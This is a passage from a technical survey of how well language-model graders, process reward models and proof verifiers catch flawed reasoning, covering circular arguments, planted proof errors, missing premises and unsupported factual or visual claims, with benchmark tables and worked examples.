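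Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sort such records by behavior. On many flawed solutions with right answers, the graders solved the problem themselves, compared answers, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. The sorting was rough. In a sample of 100 records, it matched human labels on 73 percent for how the grader worked and 75 percent for how it treated the flaw. Only summaries of the reasoning were available for some commercial models.

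Sun and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell valid from flawed solutions. In each pair below, the first number is the percentage of flawed solutions that the model itself rejected and the second is the probe's accuracy.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 / 97.3 | 88.3 / 95.8 | 100.0 / 98.1 |
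| Missing premise | 68.2 / 66.4 | 63.0 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 78.0 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 / 84.0 | 17.2 / 84.1 | 50.0 / 92.5 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 / 56.9 | 13.7 / 65.5 | 37.5 / 70.0 |

The large gap for shuffled solutions means that the models' internal activity reflected the disorder but their verdicts mostly did not. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' right final answers. Another possibility is that the models noticed the disorder but did not consider it an error. GPT-5.4, for example, called the steps of one shuffled solution scrambled but found no real logical flaw, even though its instructions included the graded example of a shuffled solution marked as an error. A PRM receives no such instructions, so its verdict on a shuffled solution depends on what was labeled an error in its training data.

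Sun and colleagues suggest two causes for PRMs but tested neither. One is that a PRM gives too little weight to earlier steps, so it accepts a statement that is true on its own but lacks support. The other is that many training labels depend on whether a model can still reach the right answer from a given step, which a strong model often can despite a gap in the reasoning.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* includes a process-error test with 738 pairs of solutions to questions about images. Both solutions in a pair reach the right answer, but one contains a planted error, which may be a contradiction, a circular dependency or an unsupported inference. The judge model has to pick the better solution and can't do so by comparing answers. However, the format makes the task easier in another way, because it reveals that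 one solution is worse.

### Why circular reasoning looks both easy and hard

The 91 percent detection rate for circular solutions seems to conflict with results from PRMBench, where open PRMs barely beat guessing on circular logic. Even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen detector flagged only 22.8 percent of the wrong steps there, yet it was one of four judges that caught 74 to 91 percent of the circular solutions in the study by Sun and colleagues. The two benchmarks differ in how they build these cases, what they score and what they count as an error.

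| | PRMBench | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the case is built | GPT-4o adds a loop to a correct solution | Gemini 3 Flash replaces the solution with confident assertions |
| What the detector must do | Flag each wrong step | Reject the solution as a whole |
| What makes it an error | The chain returns to an earlier point | Nothing in the chain supports the answer |

How the circular solutions were constructed probably matters most. In a PRMBench solution, the circular reasoning can consist of true statements, and the surrounding steps may still derive the answer. Sun and colleagues told Gemini to avoid arithmetic where possible and to use elaborate academic language. The resulting solutions contain almost no derivation and read unlike normal ones, so a detector could reject them for their style or lack of calculations without recognizing the circular reasoning.

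Scoring whole solutions also raises the detection rate. Suppose a detector flags 22.8 percent of wrong steps and 5.7 percent of correct ones, as the larger Qwen detector did on PRMBench's circular cases. If its flags were independent of each other, the chance that it flags at least one step in a 12-step solution with 3 wrong steps would be

1 − (1 − 0.228)³ × (1 − 0.057)⁹ ≈ 0.73

The detection rate goes from 23 to 73 percent with no improvement in the detector. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 51 percent for a correct 12-step solution. Real flags are not independent, so these figures are not estimates of the Qwen detector's performance, but they show how much step rates and solution rates can differ.

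The two studies also label errors differently. PRMBench treats circular logic as a form of redundancy, so a detector that accepts true but unnecessary steps will score badly there. Some of the other study's labels are also disputable. The solution about Jeff's trucks says that 20, when doubled to represent the cars, completes the set of 60. This amounts to a correct check that 20 trucks and 40 cars fit the problem, which is a legitimate way to support an answer. The solution doesn't really explain why no other number would work, but a grader could reasonably give it some credit.

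The two results are therefore compatible. PRMs often reject solutions that only assert their answers, and they usually pass true steps that go in a loop. Neither benchmark isolates the classic circular proof, in which a detailed and otherwise normal argument assumes its conclusion, so the 91 percent figure shouldn't be taken as the detection rate for that error.

### Planted errors in Olympiad proofs

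Detectors get less help from the final answer when they check proofs, because many proof problems don't have one. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduced Trojan-Bench in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* Its human-made part contains 48 candidate proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct proofs and planted errors that should lose a certain number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts then graded every proof from 0 to 7 and settled their disagreements.

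| Label | Count | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | 27 | A broad group that includes many unjustified claims |
| Misapplied theorem | 18 | Unmet conditions, or the wrong theorem altogether |
| Conceptual error | 12 | A wrong construction or a misread problem |
| Computational slip | 8 | A minor mistake that leaves the main argument intact |
| Incomplete justification | 6 | Technically correct, but some conditions or steps lack an explanation |
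| None | 6 | No planted error |

Most of these errors are invalid inferences or omissions, though the labels don't separate the two. A logical gap might be a conclusion that doesn't follow or one whose supporting step is missing.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 language models as graders. In one setting, a model received a reference solution and the marking scheme along with the proof. In the other, called blind, it received only the problem and the proof, which is what a detector normally gets. They measured agreement with the experts by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a version of kappa in which large disagreements count for more:

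QWK = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)² / 49

Here O_ij is how often the experts gave grade i and the model gave grade j, and E_ij is how often this would happen by chance. A difference of one point has a weight of 1/49, while a 7 for a proof that deserves 0 has a weight of 1. The two experts' grades had a QWK of 0.76 with each other.

The table gives results for six of the models, using the most common grade from 16 attempts. "Bias" is the average number of points by which a model's grade exceeded the experts' grade.

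| Grader | QWK with marking scheme | QWK blind | Bias with marking scheme | Bias blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, extended reasoning | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.45 | 0.33 | +1.38 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | +3.04 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.79 |

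Across all models and ways of combining attempts, the best QWK was 0.69 with the marking scheme and 0.53 without it. With the scheme, most models were too generous, and GPT-4o gave almost every proof close to full marks. Without it, several of the stronger models became too strict, so their lower agreement doesn't come only from missed errors.

Three models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2.5, had a higher QWK in the blind setting, where they graded without the marking scheme. The experts gave one proof 0 points because its central construction was wrong. In the blind setting, Qwen3-8B recognized that the construction failed and gave the proof an average of 0.85 points. With the scheme, its average rose to 5.75 because it awarded credit for showing that a graph was connected and planar, claims it had rejected in the blind setting. It seems to have matched the proof's outline to the scheme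 without checking whether the claims followed. A list of expected steps can evidently mislead a weak grader much as a correct final answer can.

Some of the weakness comes from how a model settles on a grade. Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defense of every grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair those defenses were. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's QWK from 0.33 to 0.57 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's from 0.45 to 0.63. The method requires a reference solution, so it can't be used in the blind setting.

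Fine-tuning on proofs with automatically planted errors had a similar limit. When Qwen3.5-9B had a marking scheme, fine-tuning raised its QWK from 0.02 to 0.35 and cut its bias from +3.23 to +0.27. In the blind setting, QWK rose only from 0.06 to 0.07. The training seems to have helped the model use the scheme and inflate grades less, but there is little sign that it learned to find flaws unaided.

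Trained PRMs played only a minor part in these tests. Math-Shepherd and an RLHFlow PRM each chose the best of 16 grading attempts by another model, with little consistent effect. With Gemini-3-Pro-Preview as the grader, QWK was 0.45 for a single attempt, 0.45 with Math-Shepherd and 0.50 with the RLHFlow PRM. With Kimi-K2.5, both PRMs lowered QWK. These results don't show whether either PRM would find the planted errors, because neither was used to mark the steps of the proofs.

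Agreement on grades also doesn't measure how often a grader detects errors. A grader can find every error and disagree about how many points to deduct, or arrive at the right grade by penalizing a sound step. The main results don't break performance down by error type, and the dataset is too small to support much of a breakdown. With 27 logical gaps, a measured detection rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. One more miss among the 8 computational slips would lower the detection rate for that type by 12.5 percentage points. The effective samples are even smaller because all the errors come from only six problems and some proofs contain more than one error.

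## Misread, misused and missing premises

A solution with correct arithmetic and valid inferences can still fail if it uses a condition the problem never gave or overlooks one it did. Omissions are harder for a detector to catch than added conditions, because every written argument leaves something out. The detector has to distinguish harmful omissions from ordinary brevity, and careful readers disagree about which omissions are harmful.

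### Four faults in one problem

A class has more than 10 and at most 40 pupils. When they line up in rows of 4, one pupil is left over, and the same happens in rows of 6. What are the possible class sizes? One less than the class size is a multiple of both 4 and 6, and therefore of 12, so the class has 13, 25 or 37 pupils.

| Fault | Flawed solution | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A given condition misread | No pupil is left over, so the size is a multiple of both 4 and 6, and therefore of 12. | 12, 24 or 36 |
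| A condition assumed but never given | One less than the size is a multiple of both 4 and 6, and therefore of 12. The class has at most 30 pupils. | 13 or 25 |
| A required case left out | One less than the size is a multiple of both 4 and 6, and therefore of 12. 12 + 1 = 13 and 24 + 1 = 25. | 13 or 25 |
| A true claim without its argument | The size is one more than a multiple of 12. | 13, 25 or 37 |

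The misread condition and the assumed condition each appear in a line that a detector can compare with the problem, but the missing case doesn't. The text also doesn't show whether the writer forgot 36 or relied on a hidden premise, which is an unstated assumption that an argument depends on, in this case a limit of 30.

Most of these faults are premise errors. The assumed limit of 30 is a premise error if the solution treats it as part of the problem, but an unsupported factual claim if the solution presents it as a fact about schools.

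The last solution has the right answer and may not be faulty, but it doesn't explain why the number is 12. That is the one step where a mistake is likely, because a solver who simply multiplied 4 by 6 would look for multiples of 24 and find only 25.

### When a skipped step is an error

Some proof verifiers handle this problem by grading the severity of faults. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems in which a language model must classify every issue as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the logical chain of the proof. The instructions give as examples the miscalculation 2 + 3 = 6 and the false rule that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D. After finding a critical error, the verifier must skip the steps that depend on it and check any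 independent parts. If it finds a justification gap, it must explain the gap.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of labels. An "error" is an incorrect claim or calculation, and a "gap" is a required claim without support. Under its instructions, a proof may assert standard facts but must support the crux of the problem. This is a sensible rule for what a proof may leave out, because it depends on what the problem is about instead of how much the writer skipped. For example, the multiple of 12 needs a reason in an exercise on common multiples, but hardly needs one in an Olympiad proof that uses it in passing.

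A misread or invented condition is normally a critical error, because the rest of the solution answers a different problem. A true claim stated without proof is a gap. A missing case can be either a critical error or a gap. If the conclusion also holds in that case, the writer can repair the proof by adding a few lines, but in the class problem the missing case changes the answer. A detector has to work out the missing case itself to classify the omission correctly.

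The IMO instructions also forbid the verifier from filling gaps in a solution. A capable model can easily work out a missing step itself and then give the solution credit for it, as GPT-6 Astra did with the problem about Jeff's trucks.

Other verifiers differ in which errors they treat as grounds for rejection. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, have a model label each suspected error as substantial, minor or not real, and reject a solution only for a substantial error. They note that minor errors are acceptable in a proof sketch but could cause serious accidents in production. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, use a "pedantry filter", a model that reviews each rejection and overturns it only if every listed issue is cosmetic. Their system can also accept a step by recording the missing premise as a standard convention of the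 field.

That second route seems riskier. When Gupta and colleagues ran the same system on science questions, 52 of the 54 answers it accepted without an added convention were right, compared with 40 of the 51 that needed one. The two groups contain different questions, so the conventions may not have caused the difference. But one recorded convention restricted a question about high-energy physics to quantum field theories, which changes the question.

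### What instructions can fix

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares omissions with errors that are visible in the text. The researchers planted errors in chains of reasoning about 400 everyday scenarios. Each scenario has an image and a short text, and each chain ends with a judgment about whether an action is morally acceptable. For an omission, the researchers deleted a sentence that the judgment depended on and edited the surrounding text so that it still read smoothly. For a contradiction, they reversed the claim in such a sentence. For a fabrication, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the text supports.

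Each of 800 people saw one chain and was asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. A language model also judged the chains under three prompts. The generic prompt asked the same question, the second defined the three error types, and the third added an instruction to look for a missing premise. The table gives the percentage of chains flagged.

| Judge | Correct chains (false alarms) | Omissions | Contradictions | Fabrications |
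|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 39.4 | 69.0 | 66.3 |
| Model, generic prompt | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 |
| Model, prompt with error types | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| Model, prompt aimed at omissions | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

Under the generic prompt, the model flagged omissions only 11 percentage points more often than correct chains. Defining the error types raised that difference to 59 points without adding false alarms. The model could therefore recognize many of the omissions it had not flagged. It may not have looked for them, or it may have noticed them but not counted a missing premise as a "factual or logical error".

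The prompt aimed at omissions caught 11 more of every 100 omissions than the prompt with error types, but it also flagged 30 more of every 100 correct chains and caught fewer contradictions and fabrications. This looks mostly like a lower threshold for calling something an omission. By the odds rule, a flag on a chain that might have an omission multiplies the odds that it does by about 4 under the prompt with error types, and by 1.8 under the prompt aimed at omissions.

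The 79 percent is probably somewhat too high. When Park and colleagues built the test, they had GPT-5.2 check each planted error against the same three definitions and redid any edit that failed, which favors omissions that a model with those definitions can detect. The errors are also artificial, and moral judgments about images are very different from mathematics.

Still, in a separate comparison of six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, omissions were the hardest type for every model to catch. The models caught 30 to 68 percent of omissions, compared with 50 to 88 percent of fabrications and 70 to 94 percent of contradictions. According to the paper's appendix, these runs used the generic prompt, but a remark in the main text suggests they used the prompt with error types.

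Repeating the question helped little. In a test with five calls per chain, the verifier detected every contradiction in all five calls, but it caught only 42 percent of the omissions in at least one call. It mostly missed the same omissions each time, so a majority vote would not have removed these errors.

Some of the apparent misses may reflect disagreement about how much a chain can leave out. Two people who checked the original chains agreed on 96.6 percent of them, and most of their disagreements were about borderline omissions. People also reported errors more often when a chain's verdict differed from the benchmark's. They flagged 31 percent of omissions and 4 percent of correct chains when the verdicts matched, and 48 percent of omissions and 27 percent of correct chains when they differed. Much of the higher detection rate came from people who reported an error in any chain whose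 conclusion they disliked.

A new prompt can't help a PRM that only outputs scores, and training on suitable labels doesn't guarantee that a PRM will catch these errors. The medical PRM trained on deleted prerequisites caught only 53.4 percent of them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 49 percent of solutions with missing reasoning.

Instructions had a less favorable effect in mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model judged 204 competition proofs. With a general prompt adapted from ProcessBench, the model accepted nearly all the correct proofs, but only 18 percent of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the prompt from *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, it accepted 87 percent of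 the correct proofs, and 58 percent of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that the model accepted about a seventh as many wrong proofs with the IMO prompt.

The same prompts give a different picture on hard problems with numerical answers, where half of the solutions had the right answer. The published rates imply the following rejections:

| Prompt | Solutions with wrong answers rejected | Solutions with right answers rejected |
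|---|---|---|
| General | 46 percent | 25 percent |
| IMO pipeline | 92 percent | 84 percent |

Some solutions with right answers surely deserved rejection for bad reasoning. But a judge that rejects 84 percent of one group and 92 percent of the other barely distinguishes them. The strict prompt raised the model's standard for accepting a solution but did not make it much better at finding errors on these problems.

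Training produced a similar result. Mahdavi and colleagues trained the model on proofs that people had marked correct or incorrect, using a third prompt. Precision rose from 23 to 54 percent on the competition proofs, but only from 60 to 63 percent on the numerical problems, a change within the noise. They suspect that the model learned to spot missing justifications and set a better threshold, but did not get much better at checking the mathematics.

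### Gaps in proofs by strong models

Planted omissions may differ from those that models make on their own. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects natural errors in difficult mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions, without tools, to 80 problems from ten competitions, mostly from 2024 or later. Of the 200 solutions kept, 78.5 percent answer open-ended questions, where a detector can't just check a short final answer.

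Mathematically trained annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and judged 780 of them wrong. A step fails if it contains a mistake, builds on an earlier mistake or relies on a result without adequate justification. For example, a step that says X follows from Y earns no credit unless the solution has established Y. The labels don't distinguish between critical errors, gaps and inherited errors.

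Pandit and colleagues tested 29 detectors and reported two scores for each. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct steps accepted, and balanced F1, which ProcessBench also uses, is the harmonic mean of the same two rates. Both rates can be calculated from these scores, but the calculation doesn't show which is which. In the published plots, the weaker critics accept nearly all correct steps and miss most wrong ones. The larger rate is assumed to be the share of correct steps accepted for every model in the table.

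| Detector | Wrong steps flagged (percent) | Correct steps flagged (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 11.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7 | 2.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.1 | 10.5 |

GPT-4.1 accepts almost every step, but about 85 percent of the few it flags are wrong. The Qwen PRM flags more of the wrong steps, but only about 60 percent of the steps it flags are wrong, compared with 42 percent of all steps in the benchmark. Its score for locating the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on this benchmark.

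Ability matters more in these results than it did in the study of moral judgments. The critics rank roughly in order of how well they solve hard problems themselves. Longer reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain, which fits the consistent misses that Park and colleagues found.

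Asking for a verdict on every step, instead of the position of the first error, helped only some models. When Pandit and colleagues tried this, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for locating the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

Seed-OSS-36B, acting as the critic, accepted a step with a missing argument in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to problem A6 from the 2023 IMO shortlist. Gemini showed that an equation holds for a single input and then treated it as true in general. The annotator objected that two polynomials can be equal at one point without being identical, so their coefficients need not match. For example, x² and 2x − 1 are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. The critic did not mention the generalization.

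The other step, from Claude Sonnet 4's solution to problem A1 from the 2024 shortlist, is the false claim that if a number α is not an even integer, then α = m + β, where m is odd and β is at least 2/3 and less than 1. The annotator pointed out that this omits the case where m is even and β lies between 0 and 1/3. The number 2.2 falls into that case and doesn't have the claimed form, so a detector could have exposed the omission by trying a few values.

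The same step also has a justification gap. It cites Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how evenly the multiples of a number spread out, without giving the estimate or choice of n that the argument needs. So a single "wrong" label on this step covers both a missing case and a missing justification.

More recent work on the same solutions shows that gpt-oss-120b can find many more errors with a different procedure. Nie and colleagues first have the model propose possible errors in the whole solution and in smaller parts of it. The model then judges each proposal separately. They compared methods under the condition that a method may reject at most 5 percent of the valid solutions:

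| Method | Invalid solutions rejected (percent) |
|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole solution | 54.4 |
| Vote of 16 judgments | 69.2 |
| Separate proposal and judgment of errors | 84.7 |

They chose the thresholds for voting and for their own method using the test solutions, so both would probably do somewhat worse on new solutions. The gain still suggests that the model recognizes many errors when it is directed to them, as it was by the list of error types. It doesn't show how many of those errors were omissions.

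### A misreading built into the start

Theoria, the system by Saldivar and Slivinski, tries to make hidden premises visible by changing the format of the solution. A language model rewrites the solution as a series of states S_0, S_1, S_2 and so on, where each state lists what the argument has established and what it still has to find. Every step from one state to the next carries one justification: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other models check whether the justification accounts for every change:

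Δ(S_{i−1}, S_i) ⊆ L(e_i)

Here Δ is the set of changes between two states, and L(e_i) is the set of changes that the justification e_i permits.

In the class problem, suppose one state gives the size as one more than a multiple of 12 and the next gives it as 13 or 25. Listing the multiples of 12 doesn't rule out 37, so the step fails. If the solution adds the limit of 30 as a new line, a judge can check the problem and will find no such limit. The judge can reject either version without reconstructing the whole argument.

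Saldivar and Slivinski tested the idea on 95 machine-written proofs, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 caught 29 of 32 hidden premises when it checked the proofs state by state, and 20 of 32 when it judged each proof as a whole. As Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted, the two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems, because those errors are already visible in ordinary prose.

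The format may not fully explain the nine extra hidden premises. The state-by-state check also uses specialized judges, and the one for computations has explicit instructions to look for hidden assumptions. In the study of moral judgments, changing the instructions alone had a larger effect than this. The system is also strict, declining to certify 22 of the 30 wrong answers and 58 of the 155 right ones on a set of 185 expert-level questions.

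The format has a limit, which Saldivar and Slivinski state themselves. Their example is a starting state that reads "at most" as "at least". The argument runs as follows:

1. The step checks look at changes from one state to the next.
2. A misread condition in S_0 carries over into every later state, so it never appears as a change.
3. Each later step can be perfectly valid for the problem as misread.
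4. Every check of the later steps can therefore pass, although the solution answers the wrong problem.

The conclusion follows, but premise 1 covers only checks that compare states with each other. Theoria's judges also receive the problem text, and one of them compares S_0 with it. PRMs and prompted critics normally read the problem too, and in LSR-Ben both kinds of detector located contradictions of the problem more often than any other type of error. The argument shows that a detector must consult the problem to catch misreadings, but it doesn't show that misreadings are undetectable.

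Premise 2 requires the misreading to enter the starting state, S_0. In Theoria, the model that rewrites the solution also writes S_0 and is given the problem, so the misreading enters S_0 only if that model repeats it. If the model copies the conditions correctly, the solver's misreading no longer matches S_0, and the first step that relies on it should fail.

Premise 3 holds for only some misreadings. A solver who reads "at most 40 pupils" as "at least 40" gets the endless list 49, 61, 73 and so on, which should raise suspicion. But if the solver reads "one is left over" as "none is left over", the answers are 12, 24 and 36, and nothing in the later steps looks odd.

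A misreading is therefore dangerous when it produces a sensible problem and the solver and checker share it. Models trained on similar data may well share some misreadings. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has the same weakness, because it can confirm a valid proof of a statement that mistranslates the original problem. Saldivar and Slivinski add that a term's meaning can shift gradually over several steps, even when each step passes its own check.

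### Why a share of rejections is not a detection rate

Gupta and colleagues ran the verifier Theoria on openly available models, including versions of Qwen3, gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4. Its judges raised 4,547 issues in 1,878 rejections. Hidden premises made up 44.4 percent of these issues, misapplied theorems 24.6 percent and arithmetic errors 11.2 percent.

The 44.4 percent doesn't measure how many hidden premises the verifier missed. Suppose a set of solutions contains 100 arithmetic slips and 800 hidden premises, and a verifier catches 80 of the slips and 64 of the hidden premises. Hidden premises make up 64 of the 144 errors it catches, or 44.4 percent, but it catches only 8 percent of all the hidden premises.

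The complaints may also be wrong, because nobody independently checked the labels. Theoria requires a solution to state every premise before using it, so a clumsy rewrite can create a hidden premise that the original solution didn't have. Clumsy rewrites were common with these models. In a separate run on 100 problems, 88 finished, and 52 of those ended in an invalid rewrite before any judge saw them.

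Gupta and colleagues also had a GPT-family model review 105 chains that the strongest version of the system had accepted. It found an unsupported required step in 20 chains and an incorrect step in 14. The final answer was right in 25 of these 34 chains. The reviewer saw a shortened version of each chain, so the shortening may have caused some of the gaps. Smaller open models accepted roughly 89 to 94 percent of the same chains and agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict.

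## Unsupported factual claims

An unsupported factual claim always appears in the text, unlike an omission, but a detector may have nothing to check it against.

### Five kinds of claim

A climber boils water in an open pan at 3,000 meters. A photo shows a thermometer in the boiling water reading 90 °C. Is the thermometer faulty? Probably not, because air pressure is lower at that height and water boils there at about 90 °C. A solution could go wrong with any of these lines:

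| Kind of claim | Flawed line | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| False general knowledge | "Water boils at a higher temperature in thin air." | Knowledge of physics |
| Invented detail | "The climber added salt, which raises the boiling point." | The problem, which mentions no salt |
| Fabricated citation | "A 2014 survey by the Alpine Water Institute measured 97 °C at this height." | A search for the survey, which does not exist |
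| True fact from the wrong setting | "Water boils at 100 °C." | Knowing that this holds at sea level |
| Claim that the image does not bear out | "The thermometer reads 80 °C." | The photo |

A detector has the information to catch the invented salt and the misread thermometer, because it receives the problem and, if it can process images, the photo. Nothing in the problem contradicts the false statement about thin air, so the detector must have learned the physics in training. If it learned from much the same text as the model that wrote the solution, it may have learned the same error. Lowering the threshold for flagging a step doesn't help much then, because the detector scores the false statement like a true one.

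The medical process reward model trained on data like MedPRMBench's caught 86.4 percent of fabricated entities but only 67.2 percent of replaced medical facts.

Checking a citation means confirming that the source exists and that it supports the claim. Without a search, a detector can assess only the citation's plausibility, and fabricated citations usually look plausible.

Some of these errors overlap with other classes. A misread photo can also count as a premise error, since the photo is part of the problem, but it belongs here too because the claim is checked against the photo as it would be against any other source. *VersaPRM* (2025), which introduced one of the PRMs tested in LSR-Ben, separates incorrect facts from misread context and from false assumptions about the question. A language model produced 73,829 wrong steps by rewriting correct ones to contain one of these three errors,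 or else a contradiction or an irrelevant statement.

### Backing and logic

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a benchmark for evaluating facts and inferences separately. It tests facts for attribution (whether a source supports the claim) and inferences for logical correctness (whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps).

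In one example, a reasoning chain gives a wrong population for Texas and infers from it that Texas has more people than California. The first step has an attribution error, but the conclusion is logically valid because it follows from that step.

REVEAL's main test set has 1,002 chains that three language models, including GPT-3, wrote in answer to 704 questions. For each step that introduced a fact, Jacovi and colleagues retrieved up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. Annotators then judged whether a paragraph fully supported, partly supported or contradicted the step, or did none of these. They judged the logic separately, assuming that all the facts were right.

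At least one step lacked full support in 77.3 percent of the chains, while 18.5 percent contained a logical error. A step without support can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For 13 of the true ones, the retrieved paragraph was relevant but the reader needed another fact to use it, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another 6, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs.

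The table shows how well several models of the time made the same judgments. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the possible verdicts. With two verdicts, macro-F1 is calculated the same way as PRMScore.

| Model | Does the paragraph back the claim? | Does it back the claim, contradict it or neither? | Does the step follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (11 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
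| PaLM-2-L, prompted | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B, prompted | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |

The T5 model, which was trained on examples of whether one text supports another, was the best at matching claims to paragraphs. But its score on logic is barely above the 44.4 that a detector would get by passing every step. The prompted models also tended to accept inferences. Jacovi and colleagues report that these models had F1 scores above 85 on correct inferences and roughly 33 to 47 on incorrect ones. PaLM-2-L must have scored above that range on incorrect inferences, because its average of 77.6 requires at least 55.2 on each verdict.

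Both models scored much higher when asked about facts and logic separately. GPT-3's macro-F1 was 35.6 when it judged a whole chain at once and 71.9 when it answered separate questions about each step and the results were combined. PaLM-2-L improved from 61.9 to 76.4.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble with facts when writing reasoning chains and with logic when checking them. The finding about checking depends on the test's design, because each checker received a Wikipedia paragraph with the claim and only had to compare the two texts. The PRMs in LSR-Ben received no such paragraph and did worst on knowledge-based errors. The two studies' models and scores differ too much to compare directly, but the results suggest that false facts are hard to catch mainly when the detector has to supply the evidence itself.

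### Giving the detector outside evidence

Newer systems search for evidence while the chain is still in progress. *CheckRLM* (2026) extracts the factual claims from the current part of a chain, retrieves outside knowledge about them and corrects any errors. The reasoning model then continues from the corrected text, so later steps don't build on the false claim. In *Graph-Augmented Reasoning* (2025), a language model with no further training refines the retrieved material over several rounds before it scores a step.

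A system of this kind needs a rule for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. REVEAL treats them as unsupported. The checker in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares a whole response with search results and counts wrong numbers, dates, causes and cited sources as errors, but it accepts background information that doesn't contradict the results. An invented survey that no search result mentions could therefore pass.

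Of the 40 unsupported steps from REVEAL, 21 were true and 19 were false. A checker that flags every unsupported claim would wrongly flag the 21 true ones, while one that flags only contradicted claims would miss the 19 false ones. Better searching would reduce both kinds of error, since it would find support for more of the true claims and contradictions for more of the false ones.

A system can find good evidence but attach it to the wrong person. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM to judge each step of a chain that searches for information. In one case, a comparison system trained only on final answers confused Vernon Sewell with John Sewell and gave a wrong answer at step 2. PRO-Step's PRM marked the mix-up as bad, and the model kept searching until it found the right evidence at step 8.

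*PRO-Step* also reports results for questions where the first search had already found the needed evidence. Search-R1, the comparison system, still answered only 25.3 to 62.3 percent of these correctly, depending on the question set. PRO-Step scored 12.1 percentage points higher on one set, and between 1.3 points lower and 1.9 points higher on three others. It scored 29.2 points higher on the fifth set, but that result is based on about 25 questions. These figures measure final answers, so they don't show how often the PRM detects a confused name.

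### Checking claims about an image

When a problem includes a diagram, the detector can check claims against it, but the detector can misread the diagram too. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a solution assumes a "cylindrical hole" in a solid that has none. VisualPRM, a PRM for problems with images, rewarded that step.

Wang and colleagues sorted the wrong steps in VisualProcessBench, a set of step-labeled solutions to problems with images, into visual, logical, calculation and knowledge errors and incomplete steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the categories, and people reviewed some of them. The largest category was visual errors, which include misread values, objects and spatial structure.

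Their method, explicit visual premise verification, separates reading the image from judging the reasoning:

1. The model solving the problem states, for each step, which visual fact the step relies on, or that it relies on none.
2. A second model, the extractor, reads the image and the question once and lists the relevant facts, such as lengths, right angles and how the parts of a figure fit together.
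3. A program compares each stated fact with the extractor's list and gives it a support score p between 0 and 1. A clear claim with no match gets 0, and a claim that the program can't interpret gets 0.5.
4. The scores for all M claims in a solution combine into one reliability score r.
5. The PRM scores each step from −1 to 1, and the system shrinks the scores of steps that rely on the image if r is low.

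The formulas for the last two stages are

r = exp((1/M) × Σ log(p_j + 0.000001))

final score = PRM score × 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (r − 0.5)))

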